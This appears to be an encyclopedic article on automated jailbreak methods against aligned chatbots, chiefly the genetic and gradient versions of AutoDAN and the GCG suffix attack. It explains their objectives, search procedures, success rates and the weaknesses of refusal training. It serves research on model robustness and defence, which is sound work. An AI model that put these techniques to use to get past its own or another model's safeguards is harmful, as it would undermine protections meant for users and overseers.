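# AutoDAN and the automated generation of adversarial prompts against aligned language models

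## Refusal training, jailbreaks and the first automated search

AutoDAN is the name of two unrelated methods, both from October 2023, for automatically writing prompts that lead a chatbot to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Both produce readable text, whereas the best-known earlier automated attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), mostly produced gibberish. The shared name comes from "Do Anything Now" (DAN), a hand-written prompt that ChatGPT users had shared since the chatbot's first months.

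Two different 2023 papers share the short title *AutoDAN*. The method from Liu, Xu and colleagues, here called genetic AutoDAN, starts with a DAN-style prompt written by a person. A genetic algorithm then generates variants of it by keeping the candidates that score best, recombining their sentences, rewording them and repeating. The method from Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, here called gradient AutoDAN, needs no example prompt. It writes a readable addition to the request one token at a time, using gradients, which are derivatives showing how a small change in the input would change the model's output. It therefore needs access to the model's internals. A success rate quoted for "AutoDAN" is hard to interpret without knowing which method it refers to.

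### How a chatbot learns to refuse

A large language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₙ, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). A program builds a reply one token at a time by picking a token from that distribution, adding it to the text and running the model again. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, developers adjust the model's weights until it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next in a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet.

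That objective does not distinguish requests from other text, or harmful requests from harmless ones. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow instructions in three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The three steps used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts respectively, which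 is little data compared with pretraining. Even so, the contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Refusal training applies the same kind of steps to harmful requests, with examples and rewards that favour declining. In the narrow sense used in this literature, an aligned model is one that has been through such training, so it follows instructions but refuses harmful requests. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) write in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI's models traditionally learned a boundary between complying in full and refusing outright, based on the intent that the prompt suggests.

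A comply-or-refuse boundary is brittle because it depends on how a request sounds. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI's model o3 worked through calculations about igniting a material common in fireworks, then refused when the same question was worded slightly more suspiciously. For GPT-5, they changed the reward to the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score for the reply itself, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work by other groups, which trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives along with a refusal or instead of one. In 2023, when the two AutoDAN papers appeared, attacks still normally targeted the comply-or-refuse boundary.

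### Do Anything Now

A jailbreak is an input that makes an aligned model answer a request it was trained to refuse. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) consider a prompt P that the model refuses and a modified version, P′. They count the attack as successful if the model's reply to P′ is an on-topic answer to P, regardless of whether the answer is accurate or useful.

DAN, the most famous early case, tells ChatGPT to play a character who has no rules and repeats the point at length. Some versions add a points system in which the character loses points for refusing. Liu and colleagues trace the series to a user called walkerspider in 2022. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) first saw DAN in their data on 8 January 2023, on a Reddit forum for sharing prompts. About a month later, variants were appearing on other forums and on the chat platform Discord.

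Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023 and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. Most were the work of amateurs. About 79% of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak did so only once, though 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than a hundred days. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts, and tended to get longer when OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT with stronger safeguards.

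The original DAN family stopped spreading after October 2023, which Shen and colleagues tentatively attribute to patches by OpenAI. On the version of ChatGPT released on 6 November 2023, about 71% of the prompts they tried worked less than 10% of the time. But the new safeguard seems to have depended heavily on wording. When the researchers changed 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 0.477 to 0.857. Genetic AutoDAN roughly automates this process by rewording prompts and keeping the versions that work.

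Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why a role-play can undo safety training. One, which they call competing objectives, is that developers train a single model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. For example, a user might ask the model to begin its reply with a cheerful agreement and then address the request. The instruction about the opening is harmless, and training discourages the model from refusing harmless instructions. Once the model has written the agreement, a refusal is unlikely to follow, because text in the pretraining data rarely continues that way. DAN exploits both instruction following and text prediction, since it gives dense instructions about the character and demands that replies begin with the character's name.

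The other proposed cause, mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining uses far more varied text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities that safety training doesn't cover. In 2023, for example, GPT-4 could read Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and it answered some requests in Base64 that it would have refused in English.

The evidence for the two causes is decent but not conclusive. Wei and colleagues designed attacks around them that worked on all 32 prompts adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, and on over 96% of all the prompts they tested. An attack can succeed for reasons other than those its designer intended, so their control experiments are stronger evidence. When they replaced the agreeable opening with a plain "Hello!", GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. More recently, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement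 Learning Alignment* (2026) reported support for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine several techniques, each of which the model can resist on its own. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) is more cautious, treating the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and the failure of safeguards as still insufficiently understood.

### What the attacker can see

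An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can therefore compute every probability and gradient, while one with black-box access can only send text and read replies. Wei and colleagues assumed a strict form of black-box access, an ordinary chat window in which the user cannot alter earlier messages or the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation). Other papers describe intermediate levels of access. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) discusses attackers who can see only the logits, the raw scores from which the model's token probabilities are computed. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) uses "gray-box" for cases where key parts of the system, such as the weights or the filters around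 the model, stay secret.

GCG and gradient AutoDAN need white-box access. Genetic AutoDAN needs the model's output probabilities to score candidates, but not gradients. None of the three can run directly on a chatbot that returns only text, so they depend on transfer, where the attacker makes the prompt on an open model and hopes it also works on the closed one.

Jain and colleagues object that anyone who holds a model's weights can train the refusals away, and so has no need for a white-box attack. This takes little training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, raised the rate of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, an aligned model from Meta, from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. The practical danger of a white-box attack therefore lies mainly in transfer, where prompts found on one model also work on models whose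 weights the attacker doesn't have. White-box attacks also have a scientific use. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, study them to measure how a model behaves in the worst case, whether or not any real adversary would use them.

### The target response

An automated search needs a number to improve. Ideally this would be the total probability that the model assigns to all the harmful answers to a request, but there are astronomically many such answers and nobody can add them up. Most of these attacks use a stand-in, the probability of a target response: a short compliant opening such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. Write the tokens of that opening as y₁ to yₘ, and write x for everything the model reads beforehand, including the attacker's text. The attacker looks for the x that maximises

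log p(y₁, …, yₘ | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The attacker minimises the loss, which is the same quantity with its sign reversed. GCG and both AutoDANs use this loss, though gradient AutoDAN adds a term for readability.

The main difficulty is getting the model to produce the first token of a compliant opening. For example, if the three tokens of an opening have probabilities 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8, their product is 0.004 and the sum of their natural logarithms is about −5.5. Most of that sum comes from the first token, because a model that is about to refuse rarely starts with "Sure". The later tokens are fairly likely once the model has begun to comply. If the attacker's text raises the first probability to 0.4 and changes nothing else, the product rises to 0.16 and the sum to about −1.8.

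There are practical reasons for targeting only the opening of a reply. Carlini and colleagues noted that a single pass through the model scores an opening, whereas checking a whole reply means generating it token by token. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), who introduced GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, added that a full answer would be a poor target because it fixes one wording where many would do and fits only one request. A target can also be too short. If it were just "Sure", an added phrase that told the model to forget the question and tell a joke would score very well. The target also restates the request to prevent this.

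Refusal training has mostly changed how replies begin. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of a set of 330 harmful requests. They then compared aligned models with their unaligned originals along the length of a harmful answer, and found that the token probabilities differed far more at the first few tokens than later on. Starting the reply with a refusal can make even an unaligned model look safe. The original Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". Conversely, as the researchers supplied more tokens from the start of a harmful answer, the aligned models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

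Qi and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the training data. People who write example answers do not begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal, and in reinforcement learning a model that always opens with a refusal is almost never penalised for what would follow a compliant opening. Training on examples that begin to comply and then refuse made their models more robust. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treated shallow safety training as a known property of current models, citing Qi and colleagues.

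A model can still write the compliant opening and then refuse, stop short or wander off topic. Sicheng Zhu, first author of gradient AutoDAN, later studied these failures with a group at Meta in *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024). They ran 800 GCG attacks on four models from Meta and Google and labelled the replies by hand. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model. Llama-2 mostly refused outright. Gemma-2 almost never refused, but it usually followed the compliant opening with nothing of substance, or with something off topic or absurd, such as gardening advice in response to the verb "plant". Lowering the loss further reduced refusals but produced more empty answers, so the failure rate stayed above 80%. Even when the researchers supplied the opening themselves, which is equivalent to a perfect score on the objective, success hardly improved. A better search would therefore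 not have helped, because the search was already meeting its objective.

Their remedy was to choose, for each model, openings that are easy to elicit and tend to lead to complete answers. This raised GCG's success rate on Llama-3 from 14% to 80%.

By contrast, one finding suggests that optimizing a suffix to produce a compliant opening sometimes has effects beyond that opening. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined 1,200 GCG suffixes, each made for a single request on a small Gemma model. Most of them also worked on some other requests. The suffixes also strengthened attacks that already supplied the compliant opening, even though the objective was only to produce that opening.

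### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues tried two existing methods for optimising text on Vicuna, an open chatbot trained on ChatGPT's outputs, to make it produce toxic words. The better method succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 84% on the older GPT-2, which had no safety training. The researchers also built test cases in which they knew, by brute force, that a successful input existed, and the methods still missed it. They concluded that the failure of current attacks did not show that the models were safe, and conjectured that better attacks would succeed.

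GCG followed a month later. The attacker leaves the request as it is and appends an adversarial suffix, in the standard setting a string of 20 tokens that begins as filler such as a row of exclamation marks. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes, so the algorithm improves the one it has, by a single token at a time. Zou and colleagues repeat these steps 500 times:

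1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the token at each of the 20 positions. The mathematics treats a token as a vector with a 1 in its own place and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary, so the gradient contains one number per possible replacement: an estimate of how the loss would change if that token stood there.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 replacements that promise the largest drop in loss. This cuts 640,000 possible swaps to 5,120.
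3. Draw 512 swaps at random from the shortlists and run the model on each resulting suffix to get its exact loss. The gradient is only a straight-line approximation, and exchanging one token for another is a big jump, so the estimates from the first step are too rough to trust by themselves.
4. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss and start again from it. As published, the algorithm takes the best of the 512 even when it is slightly worse than the suffix it replaces.

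Little of this was new. GCG's closest predecessor, AutoPrompt, comes from a line of gradient-guided attacks on text classifiers. AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and considers replacements only there, whereas GCG considers replacements at all positions in every round. This small change raised the success rate for making Llama-2-7B-Chat output an exact harmful sentence from 3% to 57%.

To find a suffix that works on many requests, Zou and colleagues sum the losses over 25 requests, adding each new one only once the suffix works on the earlier ones. They also sum over several models to help the suffix transfer to others. Jain and colleagues estimate that making a suffix on two models takes 513,000 model evaluations, and that attacks of this kind need five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers.

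The results drew attention in July 2023. A single suffix made for Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 84% of 100 requests that were not used to make it, and one made for Vicuna worked on 98%. Suffixes made using only open models also worked on commercial ones. When Zou and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of several suffixes worked, their success rates were about 87% on GPT-3.5, roughly half on GPT-4 (their table and text give slightly different figures) and 2.1% on Claude 2. The best single short suffix worked on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 34.5% of those to GPT-4.

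These numbers are now dated, and the claim about transfer has held up least well. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) made new suffixes with the original method and tested them on 13 open models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little to GPT-4, and the suffixes made no difference on several open models with preference-based safety training. Suffixes did not even transfer reliably between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat. Models fine-tuned only on examples of good answers were much easier to break. This may partly explain the original impression of broad transfer, since the 2023 suffixes were developed on such models.

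Direct attacks have become harder too. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and got harmful answers to 4% of the standard test requests. They used 200 rounds of 100 candidates, compared with 500 rounds of 512 in the original GCG work, so a larger search might succeed more often. They attribute the low rate to the model's size. The two comparison models gave harmful answers far more often and were much smaller, but they also came from other developers and were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show whether size or training explains the difference.

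### Why the suffixes are gibberish

GCG's loss doesn't reward readable text, so any readable output would be a coincidence. Jain and colleagues tried adding a reward for fluency and found that the search could not make text both fluent and effective as an attack, a failure caused by how the search moves from one candidate to the next.

A token replaced in the middle of a fixed string has to fit the words both before and after it. Getting from one readable sentence to another usually means changing several words together, so a method that changes one token at a time usually has to pass through broken sentences on the way. Zhu and colleagues note that altering one pixel barely affects an image, while altering an early word can change the meaning of everything after it. They also point out that some contexts allow very few readable continuations. Many words can follow "by", but almost the only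 readable continuation of "by inject" is "ing". GCG's gradient may favour any of thousands of other tokens at that position, and nothing in the algorithm excludes them.

Perplexity puts a number on this. It is the exponential of a text's average negative log-probability per token, under some language model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)] )

If a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is about 2.8, meaning that on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. If the last probability were 0.0001, as it might be for an out-of-place token, the perplexity of the whole text would rise to 20. A GCG suffix consists mostly of such tokens, so a simple perplexity threshold is enough to catch it.

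## AutoDAN as a genetic algorithm that rewrites a hand-written prompt

Genetic AutoDAN, which Liu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2024, starts with readable text and edits it only in ways that tend to keep it readable. This avoids most of the broken sentences that GCG produces.

They gave two reasons for the design. First, they argued that gradients are a poor guide to choosing words in a prompt, so they wanted a search that doesn't use them. Second, chatbot users had already written jailbreaks that worked at least some of the time, and a search that starts from one of these has far less to explore than one that starts from scratch.

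A genetic algorithm suits both points. It maintains a pool of candidate solutions (the population) and gives each one a score (its fitness). In every round, fitter candidates contribute more to the next pool. The algorithm also combines parts of different candidates (crossover) and occasionally changes one at random (mutation). It needs only the scores, so it works on text, which can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts.

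### The starting population

The attacker supplies one hand-written prompt in the DAN style. Liu and colleagues told GPT-4 to revise it without changing its length, and used the revisions to fill the population. They wanted variants close to the original, because it had worked before, but different enough from one another that the search would not settle early on a mediocre version. Rewording by a language model achieves both fairly well because it changes the vocabulary and sentence structure but keeps the prompt's argument.

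The fitness of a prompt, written S, is the log-probability of the target response. This is the GCG loss with its sign reversed, so a loss of 2.0 is a fitness of −2.0. AutoDAN differs from GCG in how it finds new candidates to score.

### One cycle, with a small example

Each cycle runs a word stage five times and a sentence stage once. Liu and colleagues call these stages sentence-level and paragraph-level, after the unit each one assembles. As an example, suppose the population is three prompts, A, B and C, which have four sentences each and losses of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. A1 is the first sentence of A, and so on.

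In the word stage, the program gives every word the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, skipping very common words and proper nouns. If "swift" occurs in A and C, its average is (−1.0 − 2.0)/2 = −1.5. A word's average can jump from one round to the next for reasons that have little to do with the word, so the program averages the new figure with the stored one. If the stored figure for "swift" was −1.9, it becomes (−1.5 − 1.9)/2 = −1.7. The stored figure already includes older rounds, and their influence halves with each update. Liu and colleagues call this momentum, the usual term in optimisation for carrying over part of the previous step.

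The program then lists the best-scoring words and searches the prompts for their near-synonyms. If B contains "quick", the program may replace it with "swift". It chooses at random, with a probability that depends on the word's score relative to those of the other available synonyms.

The published formula for that probability divides the word's score by the sum of the synonyms' scores. Because these scores are log-probabilities, which are negative, the formula taken literally would favor worse words. A synonym scoring −1.7 would get a probability of one third, and a worse one scoring −3.4 would get two thirds. The accompanying text makes clear that the aim is to spread the better words.

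After five rounds of this, the program moves to whole sentences and scores the prompts again. Suppose, for simplicity, that the losses are still 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. The top tenth of the population, called the elite, passes unchanged into the next cycle, so the sentence stage can't lose its best prompt. In this population of three, suppose the elite is only A.

The remaining places go to offspring, and the program draws their parents at random with the softmax rule:

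P(i) = exp(Sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

For the three prompts, exp(S) is about 0.37, 0.22 and 0.14. Dividing each by their sum gives selection probabilities of about 0.51 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.19 for C. Since the fitness is a log-probability, its exponential is the probability of the target response, so a prompt that makes the target twice as likely is twice as likely to become a parent. When losses are far apart, selection strongly favors the prompt with the lower loss. For example, a prompt with a loss of 10 is about 148 times as likely to be drawn as one with a loss of 15.

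Suppose the draw pairs A with B. With probability 0.5 they cross over, and otherwise they pass on unchanged. In a crossover, the program picks up to five breakpoints between sentences and flips a coin for each stretch to decide which child gets which parent's version. With breakpoints after the first and third sentences, the children could be A1, B2, B3, A4 and B1, A2, A3, B4. The program swaps whole sentences, so each one stays as grammatical as it was. The swapped sentences also usually fit the ones around them, because all the prompts descend from the same original.

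Finally, each child has a 1% chance of mutation, in which GPT-4 rewords the entire prompt following the same instruction that produced the starting population.

The search ends after 100 iterations, or earlier if the model's reply contains no phrase from a fixed list of refusals such as "I apologize". The program then returns the prompt with the highest fitness. Because the early stop depends on the wording of the reply and not on the loss used to select prompts, the search can end while the target response is still fairly improbable.

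### Why the search works on words as well as sentences

Liu and colleagues also built a simpler version, AutoDAN-GA, that has only the sentence stage. Its loss fell at first and then stayed flat. They took this as a sign of a local minimum, a point where no change available to the algorithm helps even though better prompts exist. The two-level hierarchical version, AutoDAN-HGA, kept lowering the loss after AutoDAN-GA had stalled.

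The settings may explain this. *CRaFT* (2026), a study of the internal features behind refusals, used genetic AutoDAN as a comparison attack with a population of 16 and the same mutation rate of 1%. Each sentence position therefore starts with at most 16 wordings. Each round produces about 15 offspring, each with a 1% chance of being reworded, so a new wording appears about once every six or seven rounds. Meanwhile, selection keeps copying the highest-scoring prompts. Many prompts soon have the same sentence in the same position, so swapping those sentences changes nothing.

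The word stage lets the search change individual words within a sentence. It can take a word from a successful prompt and put it into a sentence from another prompt, which creates a new sentence that exchanging whole sentences could not produce. It can also replace one unhelpful word in a good sentence, so the search no longer has to keep or discard the whole sentence.

The word stage only spreads vocabulary already in the population, since its word list comes from there. New vocabulary still depends on GPT-4's rare rewordings. A word's score is also a crude estimate of its effect, because it is the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, so a harmless filler word in a strong prompt gets a good score too.

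### Success rates on open models

The test used AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues released with GCG. Liu and colleagues made a separate prompt for each request on each of three open models: Vicuna-7B, Guanaco-7B (another open chatbot built on Meta's Llama) and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They counted a reply as a success if it contained none of the listed refusal phrases, so an off-topic reply could also count. GCG ran for up to 1,000 rounds per request and could stop early in the same way.

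| Attack | Vicuna | Guanaco | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written DAN prompt, unchanged | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| GCG | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| Genetic AutoDAN, sentences only | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Genetic AutoDAN, words and sentences | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

Every automated attack broke Vicuna and Guanaco almost every time, so only the Llama 2 results are useful for comparing the methods. On Llama 2, the full version of genetic AutoDAN succeeded on 316 requests and GCG on 236. AutoDAN's prompts also read like ordinary text, with perplexities of about 39 to 54, compared with several hundred or more for GCG's.

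The benefit of the second level is less certain than it appears from the loss curves. On Llama 2 it added 24 successes out of 520, about one and a half standard errors if one treats the two runs as independent samples. When GPT-4 was used to judge the replies in place of the phrase list, the gap on Llama 2 was wider, at 0.66 with the second level and 0.58 without it, but the sentences-only version did slightly better on Vicuna and Guanaco. The second level seems to help mainly against resistant models.

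The Llama 2 figure also depends on Liu and colleagues' choice to run the model without a system prompt. They report that the genetic algorithm did poorly when Llama 2 had a robust one, and compare this to the vanishing-gradient problem, in which a training signal becomes too faint to learn from. Presumably, when the model firmly refuses every variant, the scores give little indication of which one to build on. Leaving out the system prompt was a reasonable choice in late 2023. Zhu and colleagues did the same, noting that Meta's own guidelines had recommended an empty one since August of that year. Still, the 0.61 reflects only the resistance that came from the model's training, and a developer who adds a protective system prompt would expect a lower number.

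### Reusing one prompt on other requests

A prompt that works for one request is more dangerous if it also works for others, since the attacker then has to run the search only once. Liu and colleagues tried the prompt made for each request on the next 20 requests in the list.

| Attack | Vicuna | Guanaco | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written DAN prompt, unchanged | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| GCG | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
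| Genetic AutoDAN, sentences only | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Genetic AutoDAN, words and sentences | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.28 |

When prompts from the full version of AutoDAN were reused on new requests, their success rate fell by less than a fifth on Vicuna and by more than half on Llama 2. Liu and colleagues argue that AutoDAN transfers better than GCG because GCG's gradient search overfits a suffix to one request, while editing meaningful text produces a more general prompt. They may be right, but a simpler explanation is possible. People wrote the DAN prompts to work with any request, so a search that stays close to one of them keeps much of that generality.

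The comparison also puts GCG at a disadvantage. The table uses GCG suffixes optimised for a single request, whereas Zou and colleagues reached 84% on new requests to Llama 2 with a suffix optimised over many. The table therefore shows that genetic AutoDAN's prompts generalise without being optimised to do so, but it doesn't show which method would produce the better universal prompt if both were optimised for that purpose.

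AdvBench makes it easier to reuse a prompt on other requests than it would be in practice. In *HarmBench* (2024), a later benchmark for automated attacks, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues removed near-duplicates from AdvBench and counted only 58 distinct behaviours among its 520 requests. "The next 20 requests" on which a prompt is tested may therefore include several versions of the request it was made for. The duplicates helped every method in the table, so the ranking is more reliable than the absolute rates.

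### What the search costs

On a single Nvidia A100 GPU, the full version of AutoDAN took an average of 715 seconds per request, compared with 922 for GCG. At those rates, all of AdvBench would take roughly 103 hours with AutoDAN and 133 with GCG. Liu and colleagues list the amount of computation AutoDAN needs as a limitation.

Those averages depend on how often the search stops early. The version that uses GPT-4 to reword prompts was about 6% faster than the one without it, even though the GPT-4 calls add time, because it found a successful prompt sooner. Against a more resistant model, more searches would run for the full 100 iterations, so the attack would take longer on average.

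*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) raises a different objection, that such comparisons leave out the work of producing the starting prompt. In its extreme example, an attacker looks up a jailbreak in a ready-made table. A count of arithmetic operations would put this attack at zero, even though filling the table took a great deal of work. Genetic AutoDAN is a milder example. Its 12 minutes don't include the time people spent writing a long prompt, trying it on chatbots and revising it when it failed, whereas GCG starts from a row of exclamation marks.

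### How much the attack owes to its human seed

The best evidence on this point is an ablation on Llama 2, in which Liu and colleagues added the method's components one at a time.

| Version | Success rate | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences only, starting from a plain hand-written prompt | 0.27 | 838 |
| The same, starting from a DAN prompt | 0.42 | 767 |
| With rewording by GPT-4 | 0.56 | 723 |
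| With the word stage | 0.61 | 715 |

The DAN prompt and the GPT-4 rewording each added about 15 percentage points, and the word stage added 5. By itself, the DAN prompt succeeded on only 12 of the 520 requests, so nearly all the successes on Llama 2 required a search. The DAN prompt was still a considerably better starting point for that search than a plain prompt.

The attack in the first row also starts from a human-written seed. Liu and colleagues replaced the DAN prompt with another hand-written prompt of similar length, which contained a jailbreak's basic instruction by telling the model to act as an assistant that answers every query. Nothing in the ablation starts from random words or an empty prompt, so it measures only the difference between a good seed and a weaker one. The benefit of having a seed at all could be much larger than that difference.

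Liu and colleagues also compared two ways of producing the starting population for the sentences-only version, using 100 requests. The success rate was 0.51 when GPT-4 reworded the DAN prompt, and 0.33 when a program replaced each word, with probability 10%, by a synonym from WordNet, a database of related words. This 18-point gap is about as large as the whole gain from GPT-4 in the ablation. Because mutation is also rare, GPT-4 probably helps mainly by providing varied, fluent prompts at the start.

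Mazeika and colleagues describe genetic AutoDAN as "semi-automated", and their tests provide a rough independent estimate of how much the search adds to human-written prompts. On Vicuna-7B, bare requests succeeded 24.3% of the time, a fixed set of jailbreak templates that people had shared online 39.0%, and genetic AutoDAN 66.0%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the templates succeeded 0.8% of the time and genetic AutoDAN 0.5%. The search improved on human prompts only on the model where those prompts already had some success.

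That 0.5% is far below the 0.61 in the original paper. The two tests used different requests and different judges. Mazeika and colleagues also replaced the closed models that some attacks rely on with Mixtral, an open model, to save money. If GPT-4's rewording matters as much as the ablation implies, this substitution may explain some of the gap, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

Critics and the creators of genetic AutoDAN agree that the hand-written starting prompt limits the search. Zhu and colleagues object that genetic methods need manual jailbreaks to work well, cannot write a prompt from scratch, and produce only what crossover and mutation can make from the starting set, which may limit the variety of the results. They also acknowledge that the genetic attacks break Llama 2 at high rates with readable prompts, which was difficult with gradient AutoDAN. *AutoDAN-Turbo*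 (2024), a later paper from the group behind genetic AutoDAN, lists the reliance on human-designed prompts as a weakness of the earlier method because it narrows the range of vulnerabilities that the search can find.

*JailbreakRadar* (2024), a comparison of many attacks, treats dependence on a hand-written prompt as typical of this family. Methods that search by mutation and recombination need a human prompt to narrow down the huge number of possible texts. On this view, AutoDAN needs a seed because it doesn't use gradients to guide its search. GCG can begin with any text because the gradient suggests a direction at each step. A genetic algorithm can only identify the best of its current candidates, which gives it very little guidance if all of them are bad.

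The seed prompt can also become outdated. The n-gram threat-model paper argues that attacks based on ready-made prompts are likely to be short-lived, since developers can train newer models to resist them. DAN is plausibly an example, since OpenAI's November 2023 update sharply reduced the success of shared jailbreaks. Researchers still use the old seeds, and in April 2026 *CRaFT* took its starting population from the original AutoDAN data. If a recent model resists such an attack, this may be due more to training against DAN-style prompts than to any resistance to genetic search, and a new seed might work better.

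### What access the attack needs

Published descriptions disagree on whether AutoDAN is a white-box, gray-box or black-box attack. Liu and colleagues call their setting white-box, as do *JailbreakRadar* and *AutoDAN-Turbo*. Zhu and colleagues call the same method black-box. *AISafetyLab* (2025), a software toolkit for testing attacks and defences, classifies it as gray-box, as does *CRaFT*. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) labels it white-box, although genetic AutoDAN fits well with the paper's own definition of gray-box attacks as those that use signals such as token log-probabilities without access to weights or gradients.

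AutoDAN is a gray-box attack because it needs the model's token probabilities but never uses its gradients or inspects its weights. To compute the fitness of each candidate prompt, it runs the model once and reads the probability of every token in the target response. To decide whether to stop, it checks the text of the model's reply. Crossover, synonym replacement and rewording operate only on the prompts.

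Many chatbots do not reveal even token probabilities. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which used genetic AutoDAN as a baseline, ruled it out for black-box models for this reason. Partial access may not be enough either, because the attacker needs the probability of a particular opening even when the model would almost never choose it. A service that reports only the few most likely tokens at each position may omit "Sure" when the model is about to refuse, and the search would then have no score to improve.

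The black-box label does fit the attack in *Open Sesame! Universal Black Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (2023), by Lapid, Langberg and Sipper, which Zhu and colleagues grouped with genetic AutoDAN. This may explain the confusion. That attack is also a genetic algorithm, but it uses only the model's raw output, with no gradients or other internals, so genetic search can work through an ordinary chat window. Liu and colleagues chose a fitness function that can't be computed that way, but it gives a finely graded score that can show progress while the model is still refusing.

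The distinction hardly matters for the open models in Liu and colleagues' experiments, because anyone who can run these models also has their weights. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could get harmful text more easily from the base models behind Vicuna, Guanaco and Llama-2-7B-Chat, because those base models had no safety training.

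## AutoDAN as a gradient method that writes a prompt one token at a time

Gradient AutoDAN starts from the bare request and extends it from left to right, much as a chatbot writes a reply. Zhu and colleagues at the University of Maryland and Adobe Research posted the method in October 2023 and published it in 2024 at COLM, a conference on language modelling.

By writing from left to right, AutoDAN avoids the problem that kept GCG's suffixes unreadable. Each new token has to fit only the words before it, and language models are trained to predict such tokens.

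### Two scores for each candidate

Suppose the search has already written part of its suffix. Write c for everything the model has read so far (any system prompt, the request and the unfinished suffix), v for a candidate next token and y for the target response. Zhu and colleagues score the candidate with two log-probabilities added together:

score(v) = w · log p(y | c, v) + log p(v | c)

The first term is GCG's objective, the log-probability of the compliant opening once v is in place. The second is the log-probability of v itself in that context. A suffix whose tokens all score high on the second term has low perplexity. The weight w, which defaults to 100, sets how much readability can be lost for a better attack.

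Computing the first term takes a separate run of the model for each candidate token, whereas a single run gives the second term for every token in the vocabulary. The search therefore shortlists candidates before computing exact scores.

### How the search chooses a token

An outer loop extends the text, and an inner loop settles each new token. The inner loop works as follows:

1. Put a random token in the new position and compute the gradient of the target's log-probability with respect to it. As in GCG, this gives a rough estimate for every token in the vocabulary of how much it would help the attack.
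2. Multiply these estimates by 3, add each token's log-probability in context, and keep the 512 tokens with the highest totals.
3. Run the model on each of the 512 and compute the exact score.
4. Draw one token at random, with probabilities given by the softmax of the scores, and make a note of the token with the highest score.
5. Put the drawn token in the position and repeat. Stop when a token already on the list of top scorers comes first again.

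The outer loop then appends the last token drawn, freezes it and moves to the next position. After each addition it splits the whole text into tokens again, because the same letters can divide into tokens in more than one way and the finished prompt has to work as ordinary text.

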